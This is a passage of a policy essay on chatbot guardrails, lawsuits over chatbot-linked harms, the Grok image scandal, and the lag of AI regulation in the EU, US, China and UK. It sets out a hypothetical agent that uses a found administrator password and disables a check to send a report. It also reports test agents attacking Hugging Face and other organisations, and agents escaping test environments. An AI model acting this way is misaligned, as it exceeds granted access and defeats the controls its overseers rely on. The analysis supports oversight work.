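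OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but didn't explain the mechanism. Part of the reason is probably that safety training uses mostly short exchanges. A conversation with hundreds of messages would then be another kind of input the training didn't cover, like the encoded requests Wei and colleagues studied. Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests another cause, since each new sentence in a dark or delusional style can make similar sentences more likely. Microsoft noticed something similar when Bing Chat replied to hostile users in their own tone.

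Long conversations would produce some failures even if the guardrails didn't weaken. Suppose each reply has a 99.9% chance of being safe, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 1,000 is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. So a higher number of failures in long conversations doesn't by itself show that the guardrails degrade. OpenAI claims that they do, which would raise the chance of an unsafe reply further.

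There is also a problem of detection, because the warning signs may be spread over many messages. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is with someone in serious danger, and a certain sort of gloomy remark is three times as likely from such a person as from anyone else. After one such remark the chance of danger is still only about 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify stepping in. But eight such remarks, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 3^8, or 6,561, and the chance rises to about 40%. A classifier that scores each message separately would let all eight through. (The remarks usually won't be independent. Someone writing a sad novel might make every one of them.)

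OpenAI also reported a simpler fault, which was that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

Lawyers for other families argue that these conversations are long because of how ChatGPT is designed. In their 2025 petition to coordinate the lawsuits, which a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted in *Order Re* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT fosters dependency by storing intimate details, imitating empathy and mirroring users' emotions. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention. Even if that is true, the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can make a model too agreeable without anyone intending it.

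### Age checks, parental controls and crisis routing

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had specified one ideal behaviour for all its users until ChatGPT grew. It then began adding protections for users it knew to be under 18. Users' ages are hard to know because people can lie about them, and by October 2025 OpenAI (2025) was building a system to predict whether someone was over or under 18. Like any classifier, such a system will sometimes be wrong, leaving some teenagers without the extra protection and giving some adults a more restricted product.

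OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. They let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive a notification if the system detects signs of distress. OpenAI said in a later post that it had also begun re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notifications.

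These notifications fill a gap that OpenAI had left partly on purpose. In August 2025, a small team at the company reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and it could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is reasonable for an adult who uses a chatbot because it is private, but much harder to justify for a 14-year-old.

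The most direct attempt to deal with long conversations came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, so a request that looks ordinary on its own can get a more careful answer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. The plaintiffs count ChatGPT's memory among its dangerous features, and the summaries are also a form of memory, though a much narrower one.

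In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which leaves four in ten unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use is presumably lower. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters too, because a false note could make ChatGPT treat someone with unwarranted suspicion in a later conversation.

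There is little independent evidence. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide and concluded that all three needed "further refinement", Fortune (2025) reported. But the study came out on the day the Raines sued, before the new protections existed. The favourable figures since then have come mainly from OpenAI.

In a later lawsuit, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, claim that the new protections also failed. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that his chats began in January with a question about Stoic philosophy and moved over three months towards nihilism and death. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI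 had offered parental controls for six months by then, but only families who use those controls can receive notifications through them.

If the parents' account is accurate, the case also shows how hard it is to choose when to intervene. Many teenagers read philosophy, and a guardrail that treated every question about Nietzsche as a warning sign would flag too many of them to be useful. A direct question about ending one's life is much easier to recognize.

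### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case and 11 others against OpenAI into one proceeding and put them on hold until another judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it. By August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither of these procedural steps was a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

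Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 new complaints from two days in October, including Habib's and eight from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they weren't. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, point out that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. A claim about misleading marketing may be easier to prove than the Raines' claims, since a state generally doesn't have to show why a particular person died.

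Some of the private suits concern violence against others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" in the accused gunman's messages or was never designed to. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. He could still win, because the standard of proof is lower in a civil suit.

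### Grok and other people's photographs

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok alter pictures other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. Users usually didn't need a jailbreak, because editing a stranger's photograph was an ordinary function of the product.

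The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated both figures from a sample. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on far fewer sampled images.

On 9 January X restricted the image function in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse it, but subscribers could still make the same images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. After these actions, X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

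A text classifier is poorly suited to catching this kind of misuse. A request to put someone in a bikini is harmless if the user is deciding what to wear on holiday and the picture is of her. It is harmful if the person pictured hasn't consented, and neither the request nor the picture shows whether they have. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing email has the same problem, because the information that makes it harmful isn't in the email.

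But the case for a strict rule is much stronger here than with emails. A developer that refuses to sexualize any photograph of a real person loses few legitimate uses and doesn't have to work out who consented. X announced roughly this rule about three weeks after the images began to spread. It could have foreseen the misuse and adopted the rule before launch, because people had already used "nudify" apps to make such images.

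### When the output is an action

A chatbot can give someone harmful instructions, but the person still has to carry them out, whereas an agent can send the email, run the program or change the file itself. A filter that reads the agent's text may miss a harmful action, because the command to copy a file looks the same whether the file holds a lunch menu or a hospital's patient records.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to get a delayed sales report out by morning. The database rejects the agent's request, so the agent searches a shared folder for help and finds an old note with an administrator's password. It logs in, switches off the check that was holding up the report, and sends the report to the usual recipients. The company had allowed the agent to read the folder, connect to the database and send email. But nobody had given it the password, and the check it disabled may have been there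 for a good reason. The manager had asked only for a report, so there was no harmful request for the agent to refuse.

Testing each action separately won't find such problems. If an agent can take 20 kinds of action, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five. Nearly all are harmless, but testers can't try them all, and real tasks may take hundreds of steps. It is more practical to limit what the agent can reach, require a person's approval for steps that can't be reversed, and monitor what it does. These measures also help when prompt injection makes the agent act against its user's interests.

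OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways while some staff were using it, and that the company's existing tests had missed this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had observed, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. It concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

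The attack on Hugging Face that month showed how much damage agents can do even in testing. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only four days later, on 20 July.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The tests went back to April, so some of the activity was about three months old or more before the public heard of it. X's users, by contrast, could see Grok's images within minutes. A bad action by an agent may leave only a log entry, so it can go unnoticed unless somebody reads the log.

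In both companies' cases, the agents were taking security tests, so the developers wanted them to attack something, but not those organizations. Refusal training does little to prevent such attacks, because the commands for attacking a permitted target and a forbidden one can be identical. A barrier that stops the agent from reaching the outside world can prevent them without telling the targets apart, if it works. The incidents contributed to the pauses at both companies. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state lawsuits cite the Hugging Face attack and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

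### What incident counts can measure

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. It is tempting to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous, but the count depends on several things at once:

incidents counted = uses × harmful incidents per use × share that somebody reports and records

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, an increase of over 80%. If all AI use had grown by 80% between the two years and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, a 55% rise in the count would mean that incidents per use had fallen by about 14%. This is only an illustration, since the dates don't match and the index covers many systems besides chatbots.

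The share of incidents that gets reported has probably changed too. After the Garcia and Raine suits made the news, other families had more reason to look through their children's chats, and journalists had more reason to write about what those families found. Lawsuits can also reveal events from a year or two earlier. But companies may not notice everything their agents do, and they may never disclose some of it.

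The total is also a poor measure of severity. A database can count Grok's 3 million images as one incident, the same as a single foolish reply from a chatbot. To tell whether guardrails are improving, researchers would need the number of harmful outcomes of each kind, divided by the amount of use. Companies know how much their products are used and have some of the data on harmful outcomes. OpenAI's figures for long conversations, for example, would be far more informative if it had published the failure rates before and after the change.

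## How far has regulation lagged behind deployment?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no American or European law specifically required a chatbot to have guardrails or its maker to publish how often they failed. The table shows how many months after that launch each later rule first became binding on anyone. It leaves out voluntary agreements because they are not binding.

| Rule | Began to bind | Months | What it requires of guardrails |
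|---|---|---|---|
| China: "deep synthesis" provisions | 10 January 2023 | 1 | Checks on inputs and outputs; labels on AI-made content |
| Italy: data-protection order on ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 4 | An age check; the rest concerns privacy |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 | Prevention of illegal content; a security assessment before many public releases |
| US: reporting under the October 2023 order | January 2024 | 14 | Disclosure of test results to the government, until January 2025 |
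| EU AI Act: first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 26 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of the vulnerable |
| Illinois: law on AI therapy | August 2025 | 32 | No therapy by AI alone |
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 | Documentation from all; risk reduction from the most capable |
| New York: law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | 35 | A procedure for suicidal users; reminders that the companion is not human |
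| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37 | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
| California: SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | 37 | Prevention of suicide content; protections for minors |
| US: removal duty in the Take It Down Act | 19 May 2026 | 42 | None for image tools; platforms must remove intimate images |
| EU AI Act: powers to fine model developers; transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | 44 | Enforcement of the 2025 duties; chatbots must identify themselves |
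| EU AI Act: ban on AI-made intimate images | 2 December 2026 | 48 | Reasonable and adequate safeguards in image tools |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 49 | A published safety framework; incident reports |
| EU AI Act: main high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | 60 | Testing and human oversight in uses such as hiring |

Some of these rules require companies to prevent certain outputs or uses. Others only require them to disclose information, such as test results or the fact that a user is talking to a machine. Disclosure rules can still strengthen guardrails, because companies would rather not publish bad results, but a company can also comply by releasing a product with weak guardrails and describing it honestly.

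### Italy used a law it already had

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT without waiting for a law about AI. It used the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, which had applied since 2018. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on the service, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

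OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after it had explained more clearly what it did with personal data, given people a way to object, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The order got these results in four weeks, but it did not address jailbreaks. The age check was the only guardrail among the changes, and it was weak because a 12-year-old could claim to be older.

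The Garante had acted earlier against Replika, a companion chatbot older than ChatGPT. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the chatbot gave children unsuitable replies and had no age check. Regulators could therefore use existing law to act quickly on a guardrail problem, at least where children's data was involved.

The Garante took much longer to penalize OpenAI. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

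The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had committed the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out, but it set one up in Ireland while the Garante was investigating.

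### China required checks before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in April and issued the final text in July with six other agencies. It already had rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, images, sound and video, which it had adopted five days before ChatGPT came out.

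The 8.5 months in the table exaggerate China's delay, because the rules took effect before most Chinese users had access to a chatbot. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT there, and the companies behind the large domestic chatbots mostly waited for approval before releasing them. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

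A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter. Research systems that the public can't use are exempt.

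In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee added numerical thresholds in a technical document that companies use to prepare their assessments. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Each test needs at least 500 questions. The thresholds limit both kinds of guardrail error, which none of the American or European rules in the table does. The tests don't cover persistent attackers, though.

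Chinese companies must also block much content that has nothing to do with safety in the usual sense. The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the political system. A chatbot is complying with the same rules when it refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as when it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. China's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a country without state censorship could have acted.

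### How chatbots got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants was classed as high-risk and would have faced strict requirements, while a spam filter would have faced almost none.

A large language model has no single intended purpose. A developer can sell the same model to a recruiter and a novelist, so the draft had no category for the model itself. Most of the duties would have fallen on the company that turned it into a recruiting tool, which could neither inspect the training data nor change the safety training.

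On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, agreed on a draft of the AI Act that would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. The draft left the details for the Commission to decide later. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its own version. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models.

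Negotiators reached a compromise on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. It was formally signed in June 2024, more than three years after the first draft, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks these providers must address.

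So the Act requires something like guardrails only from the leading developers, and it doesn't prescribe particular ones. A voluntary code of practice is more specific and mentions filtering, refusal training, continuous monitoring and phased access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, but the legal duties still apply to it.

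These duties began on 2 August 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 and five days before it released GPT-5. Developers of models on the EU market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, and many of those models will probably be gone by then.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't investigate or fine a model developer under the Act. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The table therefore gives two dates for one set of rules, and the later date better shows when a reluctant company had reason to worry.

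The Act's first prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, might also have applied to chatbots. They covered systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses related to age or disability. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) gives the example of a toy designed to encourage harmful behaviour. The bans might cover a companion chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, but a regulator would have to prove more than a single harmful conversation. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to enforce the bans.

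### The amendments of 2026

The EU passed the law behind the longest delay in the table quite fast. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

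The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that companies needed and the national authorities that would check compliance. Critics thought lawmakers were giving up protection to please industry. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said the changes weakened fundamental rights and empowered large technology companies. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

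The 60-month delay is less serious for chatbots than it sounds, because the high-risk duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. It matters much more to someone whose job application goes through a tool built on the same model.

Another amendment may do more for chatbot guardrails. It makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. In most cases, OpenAI will therefore answer to one regulator instead of 27 for ChatGPT, as will X for the Grok chatbot on its platform.

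### A ban that names guardrails

The same regulation banned AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, initiated the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, traces it to the outrage over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release but only about 11 months after Grok's images began to spread, which is quick for EU law.

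A company may not sell or offer a system intended to make such images. It also may not offer a general image tool that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them, unless it has taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent this. The regulation's explanatory text gives examples, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection.

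This rule describes guardrails in more detail than any other European or American rule in the table. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The rule also partly addresses jailbreaks, since the measures must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". That presumably covers rewording a refused request but not retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals. When the company learns of misuse, it must take reasonable corrective action.

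The standard is tied to the state of the art, so lawmakers don't have to amend the law whenever someone invents a better classifier. But developers can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a regulator. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments due by 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they could read the final advice.

The ban covers realistic images of adults only if they show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the explanatory text excludes other partly nude images. One of the Grok pictures that caused the outrage showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. On a plain reading, a tool could still make that picture without breaking the ban. X's own January rule is stricter because it covers revealing clothing.

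Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The requests came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

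UA.News, citing a German think tank, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, though one day is too short to judge a ban. The lack of regulators is a more lasting problem. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators that the AI Act required of them 15 months earlier, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

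In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act does not regulate the tools that make the images. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that removing the content after the harm was done was far from enough. For the person in the picture she is surely right, though a removal duty can help against pictures made with downloaded software that no regulator can reach.

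### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some were about security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content.

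The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped their test environments over the summer. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent its latest questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Companies can only report the incidents they notice, and Virkkunen added that they sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

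The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. It had imposed no penalty by then. The maximum would be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

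The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market. An unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the EU's main law on AI doesn't cover the most serious guardrail failure of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face also happened about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine began, which may give OpenAI another argument.

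### American presidents mostly asked for promises

The US government secured voluntary commitments from AI companies before the EU passed a law on AI. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. The White House could not punish a company that broke its commitments.

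President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their red-teaming. The threshold was 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers had to report bad results but didn't have to fix the problems before release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, about a year after the reporting began.

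The Trump administration returned to voluntary measures. According to an article on Mondaq, an executive order of June 2026 led to voluntary testing arrangements for the most advanced models, and further federal AI regulation is unlikely. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Courts cannot enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding".

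The strongest federal response to a guardrail failure used powers the government already had. In June 2026 it imposed export restrictions that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, officials acted after discovering a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. Like the Garante, the government could act quickly because it needed no new law. But the restrictions were poorly suited to a jailbreak because they blocked legitimate foreign users, such as hospitals, without stopping Americans who knew the technique.

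### The states wrote the binding rules

Two California laws with very different approaches have been in force since 1 January 2026. One of them, SB 53, applies to the largest developers and mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

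SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure by requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A promise to test whether a model can help make bioweapons, for example, becomes a legal obligation once it is in the framework. But the developer writes the framework and can later weaken its safeguards, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 243 requires guardrails on companion chatbots. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break every three hours and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on a state agency's capacity.

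How much SB 243 helps will depend on what courts expect of the procedure. A company could repeatedly refer a user to crisis services, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, and still let the conversation continue, but the duty to prevent dangerous content requires more than referrals.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Private bodies might update standards faster than a legislature can, but if developers can choose their certifier, they have a reason to choose a lenient one.

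New York's law on AI companions took effect two months before California's. It also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's RAISE Act, which covers the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, much as SB 53 does.

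An Illinois law targets a single use of AI. Since August 2025 it has barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork. The rule is easy to apply to an app that advertises itself as a therapist, but much harder to apply to a general chatbot when a user starts talking about his divorce.

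In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws bind companies unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Britain can only ask

The United Kingdom has no law that requires developers to submit models for safety testing. Its AI Security Institute, whose experts timed how long guardrails took to break, needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release. This arrangement worked well for some time, and the Institute tested both Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

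Then Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the Institute access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release tests, and says that similar American organizations did get access. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, so outside testing may have been less urgent than for a public product. But Anthropic also presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, the risks the Institute knows best.

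Anthropic gave no reason, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected the US government had asked the company to withhold the model, but nobody has confirmed this. If so, a British law might not have helped much, because Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments.

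*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that both companies might keep new models from the Institute. It would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Earlier in September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI law that would also put the Institute on a statutory footing. OpenAI had also suggested that Britain needed AI-specific rules, with a central role for the Institute. The government has hinted at an AI bill for some time, but by mid-September it hadn't published a consultation on one.

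## Must regulation lag, and does the lag do harm?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people usually try to control a technology either too early or too late. To avoid its harms, they have to know what those harms are or will be and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little to justify doing so. Later, the consequences are apparent, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

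Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have redesigned it with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, too many other things depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: groups that benefit from a technology grow up around it and resist attempts to control it.

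Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. By that standard, a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is a good choice, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. An open-weight model is a poor one because nobody can recall the copies.

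Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. That requires the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Croy thinks the effects of a technology can be more or less predictable. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

The history of chatbots fits Croy's version better. OpenAI worried about fake news and automated abuse in 2019, before most people had heard of language models, though it later guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3. Anyone who knew about "nudify" apps could have predicted what people would do with Grok. Emotional dependence on a chatbot over months of conversation was harder to foresee, although Italy's regulator was already worried about children using Replika in early 2023.

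The evidence is also mixed on whether late control is difficult. With hosted chatbots, the difficulty that grows with time is mostly political. Hosted products have been easy to change, even with hundreds of millions of users. Italy got changes to ChatGPT in four weeks, and X restricted Grok's image editing about three weeks after the trouble began. Passing and keeping laws has been harder. The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI six days before they were due to take effect, and the US president set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

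### Slow institutions and slow evidence

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, puts more of the blame on institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, his account of the pacing problem, he writes that technology is accelerating while legislation is often gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts move very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight. When a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's conduct, for example, some of that conduct was six years old and the software market had changed.

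The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. A faster legislature is what regulators need if they know enough and can't act, but it will only make mistakes sooner if they are late because they don't know enough.

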